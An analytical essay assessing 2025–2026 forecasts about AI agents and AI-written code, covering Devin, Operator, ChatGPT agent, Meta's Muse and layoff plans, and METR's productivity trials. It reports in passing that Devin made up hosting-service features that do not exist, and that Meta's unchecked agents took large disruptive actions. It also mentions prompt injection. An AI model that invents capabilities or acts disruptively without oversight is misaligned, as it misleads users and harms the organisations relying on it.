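An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time and repairs half its errors has an effective reliability of 99 percent per step and completes 61 percent of 50-step jobs. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes 90 percent.

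Errors also cluster, because some websites are harder for an agent than others. For example, an agent that made no mistakes on half of its jobs and was 96 percent reliable per step on the rest would average 98 percent per step. It would complete about 56 percent of 50-step jobs, compared with 36 percent for an agent that was 98 percent reliable per step on every job.

The simple formula therefore underestimates agents that can correct themselves. OpenAI found that Operator's model did better on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, when it could take more steps. Extra steps give an agent more chances to make errors, but also more time to fix them or finish a long task.

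### Devin, the "fully autonomous" engineer

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. Users gave Devin a task in the workplace chat program Slack, and it worked on it using its own computer, with a web browser, a code editor and a command line. Cognition released a video of Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. It also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86 percent of the software problems in the SWE-bench test without help, about three times the previous best.

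The research company Answer.AI used Devin for a month and recorded how it did on 20 tasks. It failed 14 and succeeded at three, and the other three were inconclusive. Answer.AI's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) describes each task, which makes it possible to count the results by type:

| Type of task | Succeeded | Inconclusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
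| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin didn't clearly succeed at any of the nine tasks that involved existing code, which is what most professional programmers work on. This could be chance, since three successes spread at random among 20 tasks would all fall outside those nine about 14 percent of the time. The testers saw no pattern that would let them predict which tasks would work.

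Some failures wasted more time than a success would have saved. One tester asked Devin to run several applications in a single deployment on the hosting service Railway. Railway doesn't support this, but Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that the service doesn't have. Another tester spent several hours trying to get Devin to add a feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes.

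A second test went about as badly. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes how an engineer at Liquid AI gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application. Devin fully succeeded at only the simplest task and partly succeeded at another. The test cost $212.

Answer.AI's 15 percent success rate is close to the 13.86 percent that Cognition had published. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and three successes in 20 tasks are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 38 percent. Still, buyers who relied on Cognition's number would have known roughly what to expect, while those who believed the words "fully autonomous" would not.

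Opinions of Devin improved over the following months. In April 2025 tuliren considered it worth $500 a month and compared it to having three to five interns per engineer, though it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. One person could manage only about five of these "interns", because somebody had to finish their work. Cognition later reported that the rate at which customers merged Devin's code changes had doubled in a year, according to WWT's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*. This claim comes from promotional material on a partner's website, and customers may also have learned to give Devin easier jobs, but it fits with what tuliren saw.

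### Operator's launch tests

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. It published these success rates:

| Test | Operator's model | Best earlier agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (using a whole computer) | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |
| WebArena (copies of shops and other sites) | 58.1% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager (mostly simple tasks on live sites) | 87.0% | 87.0% | not given |

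Operator's result on OSWorld was a big advance, although people scored almost twice as high. On the two web tests, Operator only matched or barely beat agents that other developers had built specifically for browsing.

OpenAI also ran some everyday requests ten times each, which is more informative to someone deciding whether to trust an agent. Operator made a shopping list in a to-do app and a playlist on Spotify every time. It found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin in three of ten attempts, and formatted a short text in an unfamiliar editor in four.

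The wording of a request could matter as much as its difficulty. Operator succeeded in eight of ten attempts when OpenAI asked for a London concert hall, gave the start and end times and suggested using the site's filters. Without those hints, it succeeded in three of ten. These rates are rough given the small sample, but they suggest that users needed to know quite a lot about a website before they could leave a task to the agent.

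Operator's safeguards also took up users' time. It asked for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email, and it refused banking transactions. On email sites, users had to watch it work, so they couldn't do much else in the meantime. OpenAI had good reasons for this caution, including the risk of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions on a web page to take control of an agent.

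OpenAI wrote at the launch that it didn't expect Operator to work reliably in every situation yet, so it hadn't promised that the preview would be free of these weaknesses. The company later replaced the underlying model with a version of its reasoning model o3, which did clearly better on browser tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control*. But OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had set higher expectations for 2025 as a whole. Newport recalls in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that Weil predicted ChatGPT would move on to "doing things in the real world for you" that year, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotels.

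### How ChatGPT agent lost its users

ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, was OpenAI's main attempt to make that prediction come true. The Information reported that one of OpenAI's internal goals was for 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it. At its peak, around the launch in July 2025, the agent had four million weekly paying users. That was about 11 percent of the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT, but only 0.6 percent of its 680 million weekly users. A few months later, the agent had fewer than one million.

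Whether the agent's peak usage met OpenAI's goal depends on which users the goal covered. Ten percent of all weekly users would have been 68 million people, and the agent reached four million. But only subscribers could use it, and they made up about 5 percent of weekly users, so it couldn't have reached 10 percent of everyone even if every subscriber had used it. OpenAI may have intended to offer it to free users soon, or the goal may have referred only to paying users. If it referred to paying users, the agent met the goal at launch but missed it within months, when usage fell below 3 percent of them.

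Around the same time, OpenAI halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from selling agents to $1.4 billion. The forecast covered agents in general, so the cut may not have been entirely due to this product. The usage figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project.

### Weak ability, or users without ideas?

The same person said that people "didn't quite know what to do" with a general-purpose agent for browsing. An empty text box gives people little idea of what an agent is good for. The reporters had noticed that many users also don't realise what the rest of ChatGPT can do, such as suggesting how to save a dying plant from a photograph.

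There is also evidence that the agent wasn't good enough. Newport describes ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. This is a single anecdote, but OpenAI had found a weakness with property searches in its own tests six months before ChatGPT agent came out.

Agents were even further from doing whole jobs. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Knowing better what to ask for wouldn't have helped clients much with such projects.

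The fall from four million users to fewer than one million suggests that many people thought of something to try but then saw no reason to come back. This isn't conclusive, because new products attract curious people who would have left anyway, and someone who used the agent to shop for a dinner party may have been satisfied but had no other party to plan.

A simple calculation shows how the two explanations overlap. Suppose a task takes you t minutes to do yourself, and it takes s minutes to instruct the agent and check its work. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and you do the task yourself whenever it fails, you save time on average only if

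s + (1 − p)t < t, which means p > s/t

If ordering groceries takes ten minutes and supervising the agent takes five, the agent has to succeed on more than half of its attempts to save time. With the same five minutes of supervision, it can never save time on a three-minute booking. On an hour-long job, a success rate of just over 8 percent would be enough, but a longer job has more steps, so the agent is more likely to fail and its work takes longer to check.

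Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI had this problem with Devin. The tasks it could do were "so small and well-defined that I may as well do them myself", and he expected it to fail at larger ones. The calculation also leaves out the cost of mistakes, such as buying the wrong flight. Some users couldn't think of a task for ChatGPT agent, perhaps because few tasks were worth giving it. Weak ability probably limited its use more for substantial work, while users' confusion may have mattered more for small errands it could already do.

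Experts disagreed about how long the weakness would last. Gary Marcus told Newport that large language models would never be able to deliver what the agent companies had promised. Andrej Karpathy also thought the industry had predicted too much, but he expected agents to take a decade to develop.

### Meta's plan to reorganise around agents

Meta expected agents to change its own workforce. In January 2026, Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew up Project OT (Organisation Transformation), which Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes using internal documents and people familiar with the plan. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would supervise the virtual workers. Executives considered cutting many teams by as much as 60 percent, with layoffs in May and November.

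On 20 May Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. The night before, Zuckerberg had called off planning for the November round.

Meta confirmed the plan, the two rounds and the 60 percent figure, but said the figure came from scenarios for certain teams. It said it had never intended to cut 60 percent of the whole company and that the exercise excluded several major units. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* also quotes Meta's statement that "we didn’t move forward with every scenario from the exercise". Companies often study options they don't adopt, so Meta's defence is reasonable, and the 60 percent figure was not a target that it missed.

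Zuckerberg gave better evidence of a shortfall in July, when he told staff that the development of agents over at least the previous four months "hasn’t really accelerated in the way that we expected". He still expected benefits within three to six months, or by January 2027 at the latest.

Meta's internal figures suggest what went wrong. In June its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that changes to the code of internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220 percent in a year, while changes that gave users new or improved features had risen only 36 percent. Major technical and security incidents rose 40 percent, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70 percent. An internal post in April blamed unchecked agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Meta declined to comment on these data.

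New and improved features rose 36 percent, which would please most software companies, but code grew much more, and the rise doesn't support a plan to run teams with less than half their people. It is unclear from the figures how much of the rise came from agents. The incidents also resemble compounding error. An unsupervised agent can repeat a bad change across many systems when a person would often have noticed the mistake before making the next change.

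Disappointing agents were probably one of several reasons Zuckerberg canceled the November layoffs. The Next Web says Meta dropped the plan because the technology did not deliver, but adds that Reuters couldn't establish what changed his mind. By May employees were in open revolt. Many believed they were training their replacements, partly because Meta recorded their keystrokes and mouse clicks to teach agents how to use a computer. Some investors were also asking what Meta had gained from its spending on AI. Bosworth's figures and Zuckerberg's admission came after the decision, though infrastructure teams had been warning about reliability since March.

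### Why coding agents did better

Coding agents became widely used in 2025, while general agents struggled. Newport argues that the industry expected the skills of products like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to carry over to other kinds of work, but no equivalent product for that work appeared. The contrast is real, though his chronology is slightly off. OpenAI launched Codex only in May 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*), four months after Altman forecast that agents would join the workforce.

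Programming suits agents in several ways. Code is text, so an agent doesn't have to find the right button in a screenshot. It can run the program and its tests after each change, which exposes many errors while they are still easy to fix. This raises q in the earlier formula, the share of errors that the agent repairs. Developers can use the same tests to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. If the agent still gets something wrong, a programmer can reject the change or restore an earlier version.

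An agent's mistakes are harder to catch and undo when it books a hotel than when it writes code. No automatic test can show that the room is the one the customer had in mind, and the hotel may not give a refund. The users also differ, since programmers are used to dividing their work into well-defined tasks and checking other people's solutions.

These advantages were not enough for Devin in 2024, so the underlying models had to improve too. In its own research, OpenAI estimated that coding agents completed without human help 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

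These figures allow a rough check of the compounding formula. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling a task's length would square the probability of success, so a 46 percent success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21 percent (0.46²) on the longer ones. The actual rate was 35 percent, so either the agents recovered from many of their errors or the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of work.

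Errors were somewhat concentrated. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. They could also be expensive, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users among the researchers ran up computing bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

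### Better results outside programming

Agents also improved at other work. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026, more than 16 times the best score of 13 months earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A client who sent every project to Fable 5.2 would still get work below a professional's standard on most of them. But trying an agent first can be worthwhile if it matches a professional on two projects in five, whereas it mostly wastes the client's time if the rate is one in 40.

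Agents became better at operating computers, too. The tracker gentic.news, a secondary source, lists an Anthropic model from September 2025 at 62.9 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a revision of OSWorld, and several 2026 models at close to 80 percent. People score about 72 percent. Scores on the revised test aren't directly comparable with Operator's 38.1 percent. One Anthropic model reached 82.8 percent after changes to its zoom tool and to the harness, which let it write more in each turn. Some failures blamed on models may therefore have come from the software around them.

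In November 2026 OpenAI published results from LifeVal, a test it had been using for a year to guide its work on agents. The test consists of 169 everyday tasks, such as finding a nursery, shopping for groceries and applying for benefits. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 80.6 percent, according to a Korean developer forum's analysis, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026). GPT-5.6 had already scored 80.0 percent at about half of Astra's estimated cost.

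LifeVal tests the kind of errand that OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT agent to do, so it is more relevant to consumer products than a test of freelance work. It is also harder to trust, because OpenAI didn't publish the full set of tasks or the scoring method, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The scores are average rewards over several attempts, so 80.6 percent doesn't necessarily mean that Astra fully completed four tasks in five.

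These gains are hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that language models could never deliver. The agents of 2026 are still built around large language models, with tools and further training added. Karpathy's decade has nine years left, but progress in the first year was faster than his phrase suggested.

### Dots, the agents that suggest their own tasks

OpenAI tried again in September 2026, when it launched personal assistants called Dots. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts that its user connects. The main difference from ChatGPT agent is that a Dot looks for things to do. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices that a television its user recently bought is now $300 cheaper. The Dot checks whether the shop refunds price differences, and starts a request if the user approves.

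This addresses both earlier problems. The user doesn't have to think of the task or spend time writing instructions, so s in the calculation is smaller. The new risk is that a Dot could waste the user's time with many poor suggestions they didn't ask for.

At first OpenAI limited Dots to its $100-a-month Pro plan. Altman told a reporter that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its customers learn how people used them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The company seems to have learned from 2025, when four million people tried an agent before anyone knew what users would want from it.

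Cost was the other obstacle. In early November Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, said that a wider release would depend partly on a breakthrough in efficiency, which he predicted would come. OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models, and later that month released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it said did demanding everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra. On 2 December it opened Dots to $20-a-month subscribers. Fry's prediction came true within a month, though he probably knew what the research team was about to release.

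Ortiz describes the reception of Dots as generally positive. OpenAI hasn't said how many people use them or how many come back, and those were the figures that showed ChatGPT agent had failed.

### Muse and the evidence of sustained use

More is known about Muse, the agent that Meta launched in the US and Canada about three weeks before Dots. On 21 October 2026 Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The number of accounts shows interest, but ChatGPT agent also attracted plenty of interest at first.

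Regular use is a better measure. A few weeks after the launch, more than three million people a week were giving Muse at least one prompt and more than four million were using it in some way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Muse had already matched ChatGPT agent's peak, but this is less impressive because Muse is free for most people, while ChatGPT agent was only for subscribers.

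Zuckerberg said in October that about 25 percent of the people who had created a Muse used it every day (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). That would be some 2.5 million people. More than a quarter of users were shopping with it, and their purchases averaged over $200, according to 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*. People who let software spend that much must trust it to some degree. Sales, at least, were so far above what Meta or anyone else had expected that the company had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limit in the first week.

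Zuckerberg also said that Muse was keeping users at more than twice the rate that Threads, Meta's social network, did in its early days. This is a rather low standard, since Threads lost many of its first users within weeks in 2023. He chose all of these figures for a call with investors. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users over a few months, and Muse was only about six weeks old in October, so the figures came too early to show whether it would do the same.

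Muse is not yet a proven business. Meta plans to charge companies a fee when Muse helps them make a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Zuckerberg predicted that Muse would eventually earn more per user than Facebook and Meta's other apps do now, but he gave no date. Muse also needs a lot of computing power, and Meta is counting on making it more than ten times as cost-efficient.

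## Did AI come to write 90 percent of code on the schedule Anthropic's chief executive gave?

Agents caught on first in programming, and AI executives made their most precise forecasts about it. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. By September 2025 AI was writing perhaps a quarter of the world's new code and about half of the code Anthropic merged. The share at Anthropic passed 90 percent up to a year later than Amodei had predicted, and the company's work sped up much less than one might expect from that figure.

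### What Amodei forecast

Amodei made the forecast when his host asked whether AI would let people do far more than before or leave them all idle on a basic income. According to the transcript in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he replied that in programming, AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

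The 90 percent forecast was due between June and September 2025. The twelve-month statement, due in March 2026, is much weaker because of the words "may be".

Amodei expected programmers to still specify what an app should do, make the main design decisions, fit new code to other people's code and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make people more productive as long as they had such work to do, although he expected AI to take over these "little islands" eventually. The forecast did not imply that companies would lay off 90 percent of their engineers by the autumn.

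Anthropic's chief executive didn't say whose code he meant, but since the question was about employment in general, the most natural reading is all code everywhere. A more generous reading is merged code at Anthropic, where he could see the trend himself. The most generous reading is any useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed with him that week. Krishna expected AI to write 20 to 30 percent of code, according to Fore (2025) in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*. He gave no date.

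### The situation in September 2025

Krishna's range fit the largest software companies well at the time. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* checked the forecast after six months and found that Google had put its share of AI-written code at more than 25 percent in late 2024. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories was written by software.

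These figures were months old by September and had probably risen, but they would have had to triple to reach 90 percent. Fore reports Google's figure as a share of new code, while Nadella's covered stored code, much of it written before AI could program. Even if AI wrote all of a company's new code from now on, the AI-written share of its stored code would take years to reach 90 percent. Amodei's phrase "is writing" refers to new code, so Google's figure is the better comparison.

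The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, though these estimates are consistent with the companies' figures. The founder of one start-up told the reporters that AI might well be drafting 90 percent of the code for the visible parts of websites and apps, but far less of the code that runs behind them.

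Amodei did not concede that his forecast had failed. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, though 70 percent would have fallen short of the forecast. He also said people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers, but ITPro and The Information had instead objected to the share of code written by AI.

In October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered "on many teams" and added that this was not uniform. He had thereby withdrawn most of his claim, since Anthropic's average could be much lower than 90 percent even if many teams reached that level.

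Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, was more careful that month, saying Claude Code wrote most of the code but declining to give a percentage. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) reports that he declined because Anthropic was "still working on the science" of measuring it. If the company could not yet measure the share precisely, Amodei had little basis for calling 90 percent absolutely true.

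The most detailed outside estimate is by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He concluded from Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff that AI wrote around 90 percent of merged code on a minority of teams, and about 50 percent across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if it included all code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts.

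Readers can't check private conversations, but Anthropic later published figures consistent with them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80 percent in May 2026. A straight line from 3 percent to 80 percent over those 15 months passes through about 44 percent in October 2025. The actual rise may not have been linear, but if the company average had been 90 percent that October, it would have had to fall by May.

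### From half to more than 90 percent

In January 2026 several engineers at the leading companies said they had stopped writing code. Cherny had not written any for more than two months. He had submitted 22 sets of changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude, and he put the share of AI-written code in the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon also reported 100 percent. But an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

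The spokesperson is the better guide, because the head of Claude Code is far from a typical user of it. Elsewhere the numbers were still much lower. Nolan cites a study published in *Science* that month, which estimated that AI had written about 29 percent of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects. The share was lower in other countries. Scientific papers take months to publish, so the US share in January was probably higher.

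Anthropic's first careful figure, for May 2026, was that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into its production codebase. That figure leaves out scripts and experiments. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90 percent or more with those included. Anthropic also said that its method sometimes fails to credit Claude and that other automatic tools wrote some of the lines not credited to it, so people typed less than the remaining 20 percent.

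The latest official figure is in the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline from the first version, in October. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November update that Claude had written more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, so this is stronger evidence than anything Amodei said in an interview.

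Measured from the last due date, September 2025, the delays were:

| Reading of the forecast | Share around September 2025 | When it reached 90% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Roughly 20–30% | Not shown by December 2026 | Almost 15 months so far |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Between May and September 2026 | 8 to 12 months |
| Any useful code at Anthropic | Nearer 90% than 50% | By June 2026 at the latest | 0 to 9 months |

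The dates for merged code assume that "contributions" in the prospectus means roughly the same as merged lines in the earlier article. Greenblatt had expected Anthropic to need 9 to 15 months from March 2025 to reach 90 percent. It took 14 to 18 months, so he was probably a little optimistic too, though much closer than Amodei.

Even "essentially all" may now be true at Anthropic. According to Europa Press, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when people still wrote nearly all of it. If engineers still typed as much as they did in 2024, their own lines would make up about 2 percent of the total, and Claude or other software would have written the other 98 percent. This inference is rough and uses data from half a year after March 2026, but it suggests that the remaining 10 percent contains little handwritten code.

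The prediction is hardest to check if it covers all the world's code, because nobody counts it all. Commits, the batches in which programmers save their work on GitHub, give a rough indication. There were about a billion in 2025. By mid-2026 there were 275 million a week, Anthropic notes, or roughly 14 billion a year. If people still made a billion commits a year by hand and agents made all the others, agents would account for 93 percent of commits.

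That calculation favors the forecast. A commit can contain one line or thousands, and agents may commit more often than people do. Many of the new projects may never have users. AI could therefore be writing most of the world's new code by volume but a much smaller share of the code that banks or hospitals run.

### Putting a score on the miss

The log score needs a probability, and Amodei gave none for this forecast. Greenblatt assumed that "three to six months" meant an even chance at about four and a half months, which he took to imply roughly 65 percent by six months. Suppose that a sceptical rival had given 25 percent. The forecast failed on the merged-code reading, so each forecaster gets the logarithm of the probability they gave to failure. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

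- Amodei: log₂(1 − 0.65) = log₂(0.35) ≈ −1.5
- Rival: log₂(1 − 0.25) = log₂(0.75) ≈ −0.4
- Rival's lead: log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

A forecaster leads by one bit after giving twice the probability to what happened, and here the rival gave a little more than twice. Greenblatt, who had not expected the forecast to come true, guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" himself, although he had not published a probability either.

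Both inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If Amodei had privately put the chance at 50 percent, the rival's lead would shrink to 0.6 bits, and if he had put it at 90 percent, the lead would be 2.9 bits.

The result depends as much on how the prediction is interpreted as on the probabilities. If Anthropic's engineers were getting 90 percent of all their useful code from Claude by September 2025, Amodei would win by log₂(0.65 ÷ 0.25), or 1.4 bits.

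The score also doesn't reflect how Amodei handled the result, which worried Greenblatt more than the miss. Anthropic asks governments and the public to trust its statements about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. When its chief executive calls a false number "absolutely true" and only partly corrects it, people have reason to discount his next figure. Greenblatt nevertheless praised him for making a prediction others could check, and hoped more chief executives would do the same.

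### Why the share of code is a poor measure of productivity

AI can write 90 percent of the code without engineers getting ten times as much done, because people ask for much more code when it takes less effort to produce. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. She still writes those 100 lines, but now also has an AI produce 900 lines of code for charts and small tools that she wouldn't have bothered to make before. The AI's share is 90 percent, but her main work is going no faster.

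Greenblatt therefore guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90 percent of their code. A commenter objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of the code they merge, so such a small gain would mean the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen a long way. The commenter would have been surprised by less than a fourfold increase in productivity.

Anthropic's article partly supports each of them. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Some of the extra code was also valuable. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have assigned a person to it for that long, so Claude's work didn't replace anything an engineer had been doing.

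Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes up a share f of her time and AI makes it k times as fast, her whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If, to use invented figures, writing code takes 40 percent of the time a job requires (f) and AI makes that part 10 times faster (k), the whole job gets done about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the speedup could not exceed 1.7, because the other 60 percent would take as long as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

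The same thing happened outside engineering. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the gains were real, but human attention limited them.

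The size of the gains is disputed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the increase in productivity. To estimate what the figure implied for researchers, Thomas Kwa of METR applied several standard economic models, assuming that a line of code in 2026 was as good and as concise as an earlier one (Kwa 2026). Under all of them, coding agents increased a researcher's output more than twofold. Some of his METR colleagues disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

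Progress in the models is a better test of the extra code's value. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview staff for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI. The 45-fold increase in code is measured from an earlier starting point, 2024, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. But the difference is so large that most of the added code can't have improved the models in proportion to its length.

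Anthropic also measures who directs the work. In September 2026, when Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code, the company said Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development, so people were still in charge of most projects (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

### METR's randomised trial

Most estimates of how much AI helps programmers come from asking them, but METR tested it by experiment between February and June 2025, when Amodei's forecast was just coming due. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large, mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers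 mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Random assignment matters because developers who choose for themselves may save AI for easy tasks, which would make it look more helpful than it is. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results amount to this:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| What developers expected beforehand | 76 minutes |
| What they believed afterwards | 80 minutes |
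| What the trial measured | 119 minutes |

AI slowed these developers down by 19 percent, and they finished the study believing that it had sped them up by 20 percent.

The sample was small and unusual. Someone with five years' experience of a project already knows its code well, so an AI without that knowledge has less to offer. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown, such as the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. METR (2025) regarded "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

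Other evidence from 2025 also pointed to modest gains. Software engineers in a Danish survey believed that AI saved them 6.5 percent of their time, the most of the eleven professions surveyed, according to Michigan Public. The company Fastly found that developers lost about as much time fixing AI's code as they saved by using it, ITPro reports. In a 2025 staff survey reported by Anthropic, perhaps the company with the most practice, engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work. They estimated that they were 50 percent more productive, which is far less than a tenfold gain.

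METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 percent for developers returning from the original trial, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For newly recruited developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so the data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference.

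The true gain was probably larger. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the group's new data an "unreliable signal" because of which developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. Developers who depend on AI have little reason to join a study that forbids it on half of their tasks, and those who do join may hold back the tasks on which they would miss it most. The experiment therefore leaves out the developers and tasks that benefit most, which lowers the average gain it measures.

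METR thought developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more, as quoted in the blog post *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups from 5 to 25 percent depending on the developers and tasks, compared with an overall figure of 6 percent. Even the highest of these is far below what developers in the experiment reported.

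These results also bear on Anthropic's later figures. In March 2026 the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its newest model as without AI. Anthropic cited METR's findings when it said the true increase was probably somewhat lower. The models had improved enormously since the first trial, so its slowdown no longer describes current tools, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

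### Zuckerberg's two forecasts

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg made a forecast about AI's coding ability rather than the amount of code it would write. He told investors that 2025 would be the year when an AI agent had the "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer", as Fore reports. He hoped Meta would build that agent, and thought large changes might have to wait until 2026.

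There is no standard exam for mid-level engineers, but Anthropic's description of its own career ladder offers a rough substitute. Its junior staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. More experienced staff get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and must design the approach themselves. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended of these problems rose from about 26 percent of sessions in November 2025 to 76 percent in May 2026.

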